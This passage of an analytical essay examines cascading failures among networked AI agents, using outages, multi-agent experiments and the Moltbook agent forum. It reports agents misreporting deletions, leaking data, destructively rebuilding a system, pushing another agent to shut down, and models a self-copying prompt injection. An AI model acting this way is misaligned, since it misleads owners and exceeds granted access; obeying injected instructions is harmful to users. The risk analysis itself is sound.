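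This is one way a five-second pause could matter. Suppose each forced sale raises the rate of further forced sales by 0.6 per second, and this effect fades with *d* = 0.5 per second. Each sale then causes 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 more, and the cascade can grow. If trading stops for five seconds right after a sale while the effect continues to fade, only e^(−2.5), or about 8%, of it remains when trading resumes. The sale then causes about 0.1 further sales instead of 1.2.

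The pause in this example removes the built-up pressure, but the next forced sale would again cause 1.2 more. The recovery would last only if something else changed, such as buyers returning. If the agents spent the five seconds preparing the same sell orders, the pressure wouldn't fade at all.

It isn't certain that the real pause ended the crash. The E-mini had lost nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before the pause, and it began to recover almost immediately afterwards. But Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in the main S&P 500 fund were arriving later and later during the fall. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the reports began to be labelled as late. The recovery began at about the same time. Traders who had withdrawn because they couldn't trust the data may have returned once they could tell old prices from new ones. The researchers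 call this idea preliminary, and the pause may have been necessary for the data problem to clear up.

The flash crash is good evidence that automated traders can produce a fast cascade without an attack or a broken program. Kirilenko and colleagues point to a later example, the sudden price swings in the market for US government debt on 15 October 2014. The flash crash is much weaker evidence of a lasting disaster, because the market recovered within the hour, probably with the help of the pause, and the exchanges could cancel the most absurd trades.

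Other agents' actions may be harder to undo. Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring and emergency stops can't reduce the risk from an irreversible action, and that only preventing the action can. Their argument assumes that no check can catch the action before it takes effect, which is reasonable for an agent that can send money instantly to an account abroad but wrong for a bank that holds large payments for an accountant to check.

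## Outages of shared computing services, 2024 to 2026

On 19 July 2024, a single faulty file crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, by Microsoft's estimate. The outage was not an attack and involved no AI agents. Outages like this one show roughly how far a fault can already spread through shared software.

### The CrowdStrike update

The file came from CrowdStrike, a US company whose Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, where it can track what every program does. A failure in the kernel stops the whole computer, whereas Windows can close an ordinary program that fails and keep running.

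CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules often, and much faster than it updated the software itself. According to its own August 2024 analysis, one type of rule was defined as having 21 inputs, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20. This caused no harm for months because every rule of that type ignored the 21st input, until the file of 19 July included one that used it. Falcon tried to read the missing input and accessed memory it wasn't allowed to, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking program had missed the problem because it had also been written for 21 inputs. The company also sent such rules to all its customers at once, without testing them on a small group first.

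CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet downloaded it. Affected computers crashed again at each restart, usually before they could fetch the corrected file, because Falcon loads early in Windows startup. In most cases someone had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some firms had stored their keys on servers that had also crashed. At 15 minutes per computer, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 working years. CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

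Hospitals postponed operations, some US emergency call centres lost their systems, and banks and broadcasters also had disruptions. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, far more than its rivals, partly because its crew-scheduling system could not catch up with the backlog.

The CrowdStrike outage was a common-cause failure. The crashed computers didn't infect others. They made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the harm was widespread because CrowdStrike's customers were mostly large organisations that many people depend on.

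The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. In the experts' survey, losses were catastrophic if they exceeded $100 billion, about 18.5 times that estimate. Parametrix's figure omits smaller firms and the rest of the world, so the true ratio is lower. A common rough estimate of the worldwide loss is $10 billion, which would make the ratio 10.

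If losses grew in proportion to the number of crashed computers, about 157 million would have to crash for losses to rise from $5.4 billion to the threshold. But losses may grow faster. A hospital can work on paper for a day more easily than for a month, and a firm can't borrow technicians from neighbouring firms that are repairing their own computers.

### Three outages in autumn 2025

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had an outage on 20 October 2025. According to AWS, two copies of a program were updating the internet addresses of a database service in Virginia. One copy, running late, replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the service with no address. Engineers fixed this in about three hours, but full recovery took roughly 15 because other AWS systems that relied on the service had built up a backlog.

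Nine days later Microsoft made a faulty change to the settings of Azure Front Door, a service that directs traffic to websites. A software defect let the change past the safety checks, and the disruption lasted more than eight hours.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, failed on 18 November. A change to a database's permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise bots. The file exceeded a fixed limit, which crashed the software that read it. Because the database produced a new file every five minutes, sometimes good and sometimes bad, the network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack.

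### November 2026 and the superintelligence theory

Four more disruptions followed within five days in November 2026, at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines. On 16 November the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Fox News that a technology expert blamed "SI", meaning superintelligence. In this theory, AI that rewrites its own code sets off ripple effects in older systems that can't keep up. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that Mullin wouldn't name the expert. He called the outages unrelated and said he was 98% confident they weren't cyberattacks. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) notes that he offered no technical evidence and identified no AI program.

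The explanations published since then are much more ordinary.

**Microsoft, 12 November.** Outlook, Teams and other services share gateway servers that receive users' requests. In July, Microsoft had installed a fix on these servers that contained a hidden defect, which could freeze them under heavy load. ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) quotes Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna's explanation. The defect was worst on newer machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft had mostly tested older ones. About 15 hours before the outage, Teams traffic had automatically moved to a gateway system that also served Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Almost 14% of that system's servers were already out of service for an unrelated reason.

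These conditions can be harmless separately but cause failures together, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there are 100 servers, each freezes above 80% of its capacity, and the usual traffic would fill 62 of them. If 14 servers are missing, the load on the others is 62/86, or 72%. If none are missing but Teams adds enough traffic to fill 10 more servers, the load is also 72%. If both happen, the load is 72/86, or 84%, and servers start to freeze.

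Microsoft's systems then sent the frozen servers' traffic to the working ones, which froze too. In the example, the last 20 servers would face 3.6 times the traffic they could handle. At the worst point, more than 80% of the real servers had stopped responding, according to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026). Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that a separate mechanism, meant to keep the problem within one region, also failed.

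**The FAA, 13 November.** An engineer for L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's communications network, was installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. The fibre-optic line had a fault he didn't know about, and the router didn't configure properly. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that the engineer forced the change through and the router flooded the network over a backup copper line, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

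About 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, a tiny load by modern standards, overwhelmed the FAA's ageing equipment. Radar and radio became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the FAA stopped departures across the country for almost five hours. The FAA counted 12,462 cancelled flights, though the outage did not directly cause all of them (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The analytics firm Cirium counted more than 18,100 over three days, but included flights that were over three hours late.

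The blame is still in dispute. L3Harris points to an incompatibility between two types of router, while the parent company of the router's maker says its equipment worked as configured. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blames an error by the contractor. On 2 December he asked his department's inspector general to investigate, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

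JPMorgan Chase blamed its 16 November outage on a software bug. An FBI official traced the bug to a release from that morning, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. Customers of other banks had delays only when they dealt with Chase, and transactions were posting normally by evening.

**United Airlines, 16 November.** Pilots couldn't get the final weights of their aircraft, which they need before take-off. United delayed 811 flights and cancelled 28, according to Boston 25 News' *United Airlines resolves brief system outage; flights resume* (2026). The airline saw no sign of a cyberattack but didn't explain the cause in detail, so fewer causes can be ruled out than for the other outages.

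The FAA had greatly expanded SMART, an AI program for managing air routes, three days before the ground stop. Townhall's *Markwayne Mullin Addresses Fears of a Cyberattack* (2026) finds the AI theory "especially convincing" for the FAA because of this timing, but the timing is weak evidence. If the FAA made one notable change to its systems every two weeks, about a fifth of unrelated outages would occur within three days after a change. Also, the flood came from a router that a technician had just installed, whereas SMART plans routes. Outlook India reports that the ground stop wasn't linked to SMART.

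Microsoft has denied that AI was involved in its outage. Its first statement, reproduced in *What caused massive Microsoft outage?* (2026), blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade and called the problem "not related to cyber or AI / agents". Microsoft sells agents, so it has an interest in saying this. But the later explanation is detailed and includes embarrassing admissions about Microsoft's testing.

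### How to tell whether an agent did it

The best evidence would be a record of the first harmful change and the account that made it. If the account belonged to an agent, investigators would also need the agent's instructions and actions. They could then give the same task to a person, or to a program with fixed rules, and see whether the same thing happened. They would have to repeat the test with the agent many times, because an agent may act differently on the same input.

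An agent can also spread an outage that it didn't start. To check for this, investigators would look at what happened after the first fault and whether the outage eased when someone switched the agents off. If many companies had outages within the same hour and their only common supplier was an AI developer, that would suggest a fault in a shared model. The four failures of November 2026 began hours or days apart, in separate systems.

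AI may also write the faulty code that causes an outage, which is a different problem from agents failing while they run. Even if an AI tool had written JPMorgan's release, the bug could have behaved like one written by a human programmer, with no agent running when the bank's systems slowed down.

Outsiders often can't get outage records. Duffy told the Senate that L3Harris hadn't handed over its network logs. The company replied that FAA officials had been reading them at its headquarters since the day after the outage.

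Even with good records, people may disagree about who is to blame for an outage. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system, and that Kiro chose to delete and rebuild part of it. The resulting outage took down one customer-facing service for 13 hours in December 2025. Amazon called this user error, because an engineer had given the tool too much access. Both accounts can be true, since the agent made the harmful choice and tighter permissions would have stopped it.

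### Would agents make outages longer or shorter?

In the Microsoft outage, automatic responses made the failure worse, with no AI agents involved. Teams switched to a backup that other services needed, and the redirected traffic then overloaded one server after another. Similarly, during the recovery from the October 2025 AWS outage, automatic health checks kept removing working equipment from service, and engineers regained capacity by turning off the automatic removal.

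Agents could do this between companies by overwhelming one backup provider and then the next, much as in the July 2028 story. Microsoft could change the rules for all its servers because it owns them, but no one could do that for the agents of thousands of firms.

On the other hand, agents could help find the cause of an outage sooner. In 2024 Meta reported that a system built on its Llama model listed the true cause among its top five possible causes for 42% of incidents in Meta's web code. Meta tested the system on past incidents, so the result doesn't show how many hours it would save, and the model is now old.

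Faster diagnosis shortens an outage more when the fault takes long to find. It would have helped most at the FAA, where Duffy complained that L3Harris took too long to find the problem. The network became stable once the contractor had blocked the site in Arkansas and another in Texas. Faster diagnosis would have helped much less with CrowdStrike. The company withdrew its file within 78 minutes, but its customers needed days to repair their computers, and an agent can't run on a computer that won't start.

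Microsoft's outage was somewhere in between. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that engineers knew by 19:20 UTC, a little over three hours after the outage began, that the problem was missing servers and not a surge in traffic. They then had to find the defect, take each server out of service, restart it, patch it, restart it again and put it back. Microsoft declared the incident over about a day and a half after it began. Agents might have done these steps faster, but Microsoft deliberately brought servers back gradually to avoid another collapse.

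### Repaired every time

People who expect systemic failures can point out that some have already happened. CrowdStrike's file damaged several sectors in one morning, and one router in Arkansas stopped departures across the United States. The faults gave little warning. Microsoft's defect had been on its servers for more than three months, and CrowdStrike's mismatch had been harmless for months. A network of agents could run smoothly for months with a similar hidden flaw.

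The sceptics' strongest argument is that people repaired all of these failures, most within two days. Microsoft found no permanent loss of business email, and aircraft already flying on 13 November landed safely. Operators also learn from each outage. Microsoft plans to divide its gateways into smaller zones, and on more than 60 other routers the FAA switched off the function that caused the flood.

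But these repairs depended on conditions that may not hold for agents. Engineers could find the origin of each fault, and the fault stayed the same while they worked on it. In most cases, one company also had the authority to fix it. If agents at many firms kept changing their behaviour in response to the outage and to the repairs, engineers would have to fix a shifting problem across systems they don't control.

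Repairs also depend on tools that an outage can disable. The firms whose recovery keys were stored on crashed servers had to restore those servers first. A failure that took down both a large cloud provider and the communication services its engineers rely on could last much longer than either outage alone, even if each part were easy to fix.

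## Experiments with small groups of agents

Researchers who build a small group of agents can read every message, whereas investigators of an outage often have to work out which system did what without the logs. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents and had twenty AI researchers interact with them for two weeks, encouraging the researchers to try to break them.

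Each agent ran day and night on its own virtual machine, using OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, files that served as memory, and unrestricted use of the command line, and they could rewrite their own instructions. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server, while the other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another.

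The paper describes eleven cases of failure. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from its owner's email, then handed over the whole email with the number in it. Another, called Ash, gave a list of 124 emails to someone who wasn't its owner. Ash also wiped its own email set-up to protect a stranger's secret and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the mailbox. False reports like this are a particular problem in a network, because other agents may act on them.

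Most of these failures involved one agent and one person, but in a few, problems passed between agents. One tester got Ash to adopt rules that the tester could change later. Ash then removed people from the Discord server, emailed a second agent to try to make it shut down, and sent the rules to a third without being prompted. Shapira and colleagues describe no harm by the third agent, so their paper doesn't show that the failure spread along with the rules.

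Links between agents also prevented some harm. Two agents, Doug and Mira, received the same suspicious request to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later read each other's summaries of the day, Doug warned Mira, and Mira agreed to refuse such requests in future. Nobody had told them to discuss it. One agent resisted every attempt to make it send a message designed to spread from agent to agent.

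Another success relied on a weak check. Doug and Mira rightly rejected an email claiming that an impostor controlled their owner's Discord account. But they checked the claim by asking that same account, and each treated the other's agreement as further support. If the warning had been true, both agents would have wrongly rejected it.

The testers in the study by Shapira and colleagues were trying to cause failures, and they didn't document every unsuccessful attempt. Several of them failed to impersonate an agent's owner before one succeeded. The eleven failures and five resisted attacks therefore don't imply a failure rate of 69%. The researchers say they wanted to establish that such weaknesses exist, not how common they are. The study provides little evidence about agents in normal use, though agents that anyone can email will also encounter people who want to break them.

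### Nine days of messages

One tester told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages and to add a follow-up question each time. The exchange lasted at least nine days, and in that time the agents used about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and began designing a protocol for coordinating agents. Flux also set up a scheduled task, with no end date, to check for Ash's messages.

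This is a weak example of agents running out of control, because both were following an instruction that had no end point. Even at $10 per million tokens, the whole exchange would have cost 60 cents. It does show that a pointless process can run for over a week before its owner steps in, which would matter more if the agents were ordering goods.

The tester designed this exchange after a false alarm. Some agents had seemed stuck in an endless conversation, and their owner panicked and took Flux down. In fact, a person had been prompting them every few messages. People can evidently blame agents too quickly even when they have the full record.

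The agents were also less independent than their tools allowed. OpenClaw wakes each agent every half hour so that it can act without a request, but these agents rarely did and usually asked people for instructions. Bugs stopped many scheduled tasks from running. People started most of the agents' actions, and a fault can't spread at machine speed through agents that wait for instructions.

### Eight rewrites

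Errors can also build up without an attacker. In a rewriting experiment by Hammond and colleagues, correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% over eight rewrites. If each rewrite loses the same share of the remaining correct answers, that share is about 6%, and half of the original correct answers would be gone after 12 rewrites.

How much a check would help depends on what the checker compares. If it compares each version with the previous one and restores half of the facts that have just disappeared, the loss per rewrite falls from about 5.7% to 2.9%. After eight rewrites, 76% of the answers are correct, and accuracy keeps falling. If the checker instead compares each version with the original article and restores half of everything missing, accuracy settles at about 91% and is the same after eighty rewrites as after eight, because the checker can still recover facts that earlier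 rewrites lost.

Agents don't always have an original to check information against. The bakery's purchasing agent can compare an invoice with its own order, but an agent that receives a summary of a summary may not be able to tell where the information came from. Checking also doesn't help if the original is wrong, as with the false allergy in the hospital's record.

### With and without a coordinator

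*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) tested whether the arrangement of a group of agents changes how well it works. It compared a single agent with four kinds of group, across 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. The nine models ranged from GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.7 up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tasks were web research, financial analysis, crafting objects in Minecraft, office work, fixing software and using a command line.

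| Arrangement | How it works | Tasks failed | Turns per task | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 53.4% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Three agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them | 63.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate for three rounds | 52.3% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | A coordinator divides the work among three agents and checks it | 53.7% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
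| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus direct messages between the other agents | 54.8% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates, from the records of the runs, the extra work that coordination failures caused. Independent agents did not give 17 times as many wrong answers. Their share of failed tasks rose only from 53.4% to 63.0%, a factor of 1.18, and with a coordinator the share hardly changed. The 17.2 also can't measure errors spreading from agent to agent, because the independent agents never exchanged messages. Their separate mistakes all went into the final answer, with no step to remove them.

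Links between agents can reduce or increase errors, depending on whether they go through a coordinator that checks the agents' work. Single agents left out relevant information they had already found in roughly 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8.3% for groups with a coordinator. But when the agents under a coordinator could also message each other directly, misunderstandings and conflicts between agents rose from 1.8% to 12.4%. These hybrid groups also made more numerical errors than single agents did, because rounding mistakes passed from one agent to the next.

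The task mattered more than the arrangement. In financial analysis, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, because one agent could read company filings while others looked at the news and operations. In Minecraft, a coordinator cut the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps, but the group split this into separate jobs and used much of its effort on messages. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same computing budget, so a group that exchanged more messages had less computing left for the task. A company willing to pay for more computing might get better results from a group.

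Across all the tasks, groups did almost exactly as well as single agents on average. Using a group tended to help less, or to worsen performance, once a single agent could already complete about 45% of the tasks. This was the study's most robust finding, and it is consistent with the medical evidence that panels of agents have no consistent advantage over a strong single model.

A 2026 revision of the paper includes a small repeat with three newer models, limited to web research tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 45% of tasks as a single agent, 35% as a group of independent agents and 48% as a group with a coordinator. For Gemini 3.0 Pro the figures were 36%, 40% and 44%, so its independent agents no longer did worse than a single agent. With about 100 tasks per test, though, a difference of four points could easily be chance. For all three models, the best group did better than the single agent,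 and it was always one in which agents checked or debated each other's work.

### A catalogue of failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, by Mert Cemri and colleagues (2025), sorts failures by type. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it draws on 1,642 records of runs from seven software frameworks and lists 14 types of failure in three groups. Some failures come from the design of the system, such as an unclear role, others from misalignment between agents, and the rest from poor checking of the result.

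The catalogue has no comparison with single agents, so it can't show that connecting agents caused the failures. Many of the failure types would also affect an agent working alone. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to runs with newer models. The rates were 11.8% for disobeying the task instructions, 9.1% for approving a bad result, 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input, and 0.8% for withholding information.

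Some failures in such groups are engineering problems. *MASLab* (2025) examined an extreme case, the AgentVerse framework running on a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B. On two sets of test questions, more than half of the errors occurred because the model didn't format its output as required. Such failures should become rarer with better models, and they are easy to spot because they produce no answer. According to *MAESTRO* (2026), however, failed runs often finish without any error signal, so a wrong answer passed to another agent would look the same as a right one.

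Cemri and colleagues doubt that better models will be enough. They draw a comparison with human organisations, which can fail badly even when their members are capable (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). The review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes what appears to be an earlier version of the catalogue, based on 150 tasks. The researchers tried giving agents clearer roles and organising them better, but this didn't solve the problem.

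### When agents agree too easily

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) follows a planted error through groups of agents and counts how many adopt it after each message. When the agents worked in a chain, the error moved along it step by step. The paper also models what happens when an agent hears the same error from several others. If each of *m* agents has an independent chance *p* of convincing it, the chance that it adopts the error is

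1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

If *p* is 12%, one source convinces the agent 12% of the time, three sources 32% and ten sources 72%. A densely connected group is therefore more vulnerable if its agents count repetition as evidence. An agent that could see that all ten messages came from one mistake would have no reason to find ten more convincing than one. The model applies when agents do little to correct errors. According to the paper, errors can then spread quickly once its version of the reproduction number exceeds 1.

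Debate can also remove a correct answer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticised each other's forecasts and the group dropped a minority view that was right. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. These individual cases don't show how often debate does more harm than good.

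Researchers disagree about whether stronger models will correct each other more. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, argues that they will do so less. It reports that large models agreed almost completely and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. It suggests that this is because more capable models give more persuasive explanations for their wrong answers. However, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found fewer failures with Gemini 3 Flash than with the two other models it tested, and the newer models in Kim and colleagues' repeat experiment did well in groups that checked their work.

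Both could be right, because a stronger model may make fewer errors while its remaining errors are harder for others to catch. If a new model halves the number of errors but doubles the chance that each one gets past a check, just as many errors get through. To settle the matter, researchers would have to report separately how often models make errors and how often those errors get past checks, but most studies report only the final success rate.

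Mixing different models in a group might keep the agents from agreeing too easily. In a small test on web research by Kim and colleagues, mixed groups with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up only of the stronger model. Mixed groups that debated scored 2 points higher. Most of the mixed groups combined a strong model with a weak one from the same company, so the test provides little evidence about mixing equally strong models with different blind spots.

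### A market with 400 agents

The agents in each of these groups shared a task. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers instead simulated a market in which some agents represented customers and others represented businesses. The customers' agents searched for businesses, asked questions, negotiated and paid, while the businesses' agents replied with offers. The experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional, and the models included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

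The best models made nearly ideal purchases when the search tool gave them exactly the right businesses, but they did much worse as the number of options grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better offers.

This would give firms in a real market another reason to choose tight coupling, though it is not itself a cascade. A mill whose sales manager read each quote before sending it would lose orders to a rival whose agent sent unchecked quotes, even if every buyer preferred careful suppliers. A marketplace could remove much of this pressure by collecting offers for a minute and showing them together in random order.

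A bias that all the models share could also make many agents fail at once. If a thousand buyers' agents each take the first offer, they may all choose the same fast supplier, which then can't fill the orders. But people also favour options they see early, and the simulation can't show whether agents would crowd together more than people do in a real market, where customers remember which suppliers let them down.

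### From four agents to millions

Experiments with small groups could overstate or understate the risks in large networks. Suppose that an error has a 12% chance of crossing each link. In a group of four agents that can all reach each other, one failure causes an average of 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 further failures in the first round, and usually causes none. In a network where each agent sends its output to ten others, the average is 10 × 0.12 = 1.2, and the error can keep spreading. A laboratory group could therefore look safe even though a large network of identical agents would not be.

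Some of the problems of small groups would not carry over to large networks. Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to nine agents and found that the number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, approximately as 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724. For a million agents, this formula gives about 60 billion turns for a single task, so nobody would run a team like that. Agents in a large network would mostly deal with a few others at a time, as firms do, and many would not be involved in a given error.

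The researchers also had control over the experimental groups, since they wrote the instructions, could read all the messages, and could switch off an agent, as Flux's owner did. No one can see or control all of a network that spans thousands of firms. But firms that are harmed by a mistake have a stronger reason to check claims than an agent in a test, which loses nothing by passing on a false one.

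Small experiments can still measure how likely an error is to pass from one agent to another. If the true rate is near 10%, researchers would need to plant about 860 errors to estimate it to within two percentage points, enough to distinguish 8% from 12%. They would have to repeat the test with each new model, since one update could move the rate from 8% to 12% or the reverse.

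## Moltbook, a public network of agents

Moltbook is a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. It opened on 28 January 2026. About 56,000 agents wrote on it in its first two weeks, far more than took part in any of the experiments with small groups. The agents had thousands of different owners and no common task, and researchers could download almost everything they wrote.

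Most of these agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source program that Shapira and colleagues used for their six agents. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released it in November 2025, under another name. People install it on their own computers and give it orders through an app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It can use its owner's files, passwords and online accounts. Add-ons called skills, which are mostly written instructions, let it do new tasks. One such skill gave agents access to Moltbook, and an agent that had installed it visited the forum without further orders.

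### The leak and the real number of agents

Matt Schlicht, the entrepreneur who launched Moltbook, said that AI had written all of its code. On 31 January the cloud security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the forum's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database held access keys for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to other companies' services. An attacker could have posted as any agent, or rewritten posts that other agents were about to read. Moltbook closed the last gap at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, about three hours after Wiz first contacted it. The forum was offline for about 44 hours in all, and every agent needed a new key.

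The database listed only 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 each. One person could register thousands of agents with a short program, and most registered agents never wrote anything. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) counted 6,159 agents that posted or commented in the first three and a half days. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents in a much larger collection of over 4 million posts.

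Meta bought Moltbook in March. On 1 October the forum reported 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000 had a verified human owner, according to Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026). Both numbers had barely changed since June. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the posts that Exame sampled from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten busiest accounts when the forum was famous. One of the ten averaged 410 posts a day, although Moltbook's public limit of one post every 30 minutes would allow 48.

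OpenClaw has lasted better. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and left the project to a foundation, which released version 2.0 at the end of August. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes changes to installation, memory, security and collaboration, and OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) adds more features. According to Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, Xiaomi and LG have built agents on OpenClaw, while Nvidia, Google and Meta have released their own. In March, China restricted the use of OpenClaw in state agencies and banks because of security concerns.

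### Few answers

In principle, Moltbook was hyperconnected. Agents could read each other's posts even if they had different owners, and they could reply without human approval. Holtz found that the shortest chain linking two agents in the main network averaged about three replies.

The agents rarely had conversations. In Holtz's data, 93.5% of comments got no reply, and no thread went more than five levels deep. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days and found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. On Reddit, authors take part in 30–40% of their threads. Only 3.3% of interactions on Moltbook were mutual, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. The first comment typically arrived within a minute, but about 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post above them.

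These figures may somewhat understate the depth of conversations, because Moltbook's interface doesn't deliver long threads in full. To reduce this problem, Zerhoudi and colleagues downloaded 7,243 heavily discussed posts again. The agents kept no memory from one visit to the next, which made it hard to hold a conversation. Agents with good memories might behave quite differently.

Ideas didn't travel far either. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, measured how quickly a post's features faded in the replies below it. Their half-life was 0.58 reply levels in threads that people seemed to have started and 0.72 in threads by autonomous agents. At those rates, a direct reply keeps 30% to 38% of the original feature, and a reply to that reply keeps 9% to 15%. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents that interacted did not become more alike, and that no account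 or text kept its influence for long. Even Crustafarianism, the lobster-themed religion that made headlines, fell from 16.7% of Exame's sampled posts to 0.7%.

Some evidence seems to point the other way. Garcia and his co-authors found patterns also seen on human forums, such as a few posts getting most of the attention, but Holtz warns that similar patterns can arise without any real exchange. Holtz also found that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others. This could be a sign of contagion, but a few accounts posting the same text repeatedly would have the same effect, and Li traced 32% of all comments in his data to four accounts.

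### One list of instructions

The agents had a much stronger link to Moltbook itself. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that an agent with the Moltbook skill downloads a list of steps from the forum's server every 30 minutes and follows it. The agent checks the latest posts, may comment or post, and then stops until the next round.

When Moltbook changed its instructions, behaviour changed across the whole forum. Redesigning the list after 1 March halved daily posts. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had almost no effect until Moltbook turned it into an explicit step.

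This makes Moltbook a better example of common-cause failure than of a cascade. Someone who took over the list could give orders to every visiting agent within half an hour, without any agent needing to pass them on. CrowdStrike's faulty file also reached customers directly from one company.

### How much people wrote

Li tried to separate agents that ran by themselves from those that people prompted. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while a person may tell it to post at any moment. For each author with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours score 0, and gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours score above 1. Li classed 15.3% of the 9,838 authors as autonomous because they scored below 0.5, and 54.8% as human-influenced because they scored above 1. The rest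 were unclear.

The method probably undercounts autonomous agents. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p* each time, its expected score is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on half of its visits therefore scores about 0.71 and counts as unclear, even though nobody prompts it. Outages can also raise the score. An agent with twenty gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would score about 1.4 if the long gap were included.

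Li used the shutdown to check his method. Owners had to enter new keys by hand, so agents with attentive owners should have returned first. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports the link between irregular posting and human involvement, but an attentive owner doesn't necessarily write the posts, and an agent that posts regularly may still be following its owner's orders about what to discuss.

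Li's evidence about the famous posts is more useful. He traced six viral topics, including claims of consciousness and manifestos against humanity, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four started with irregular accounts, one grew out of Moltbook's own suggestions, and one had mixed origins.

### Instructions that copy themselves

The main danger of such a forum is a prompt injection that spreads by itself. If one agent follows an instruction in a post to republish its text, more agents read the copy and some of them follow the instruction too. Each of these agents might also send out its owner's passwords. The text need not fade the way an idea does in conversation, because the agents copy it word for word.

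Its reproduction number is

copies posted per affected agent × readers per copy × chance that a reader obeys and reposts.

With one copy, 200 readers and a 1.2% chance, this is 1 × 200 × 0.012 = 2.4. When each agent fed ten others, a fault needed a 10% chance on each link to keep spreading, but with 200 readers it needs only 0.5%. A public forum can therefore be dangerous even if nearly all of its agents behave well.

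If each round took 30 minutes, about 330 agents would have obeyed after three hours, roughly the time Moltbook and Wiz needed to close the leak. After six hours the number would be over 60,000, if the forum had that many agents left to reach. If agents were active only once every four hours, reaching the same number would take two days.

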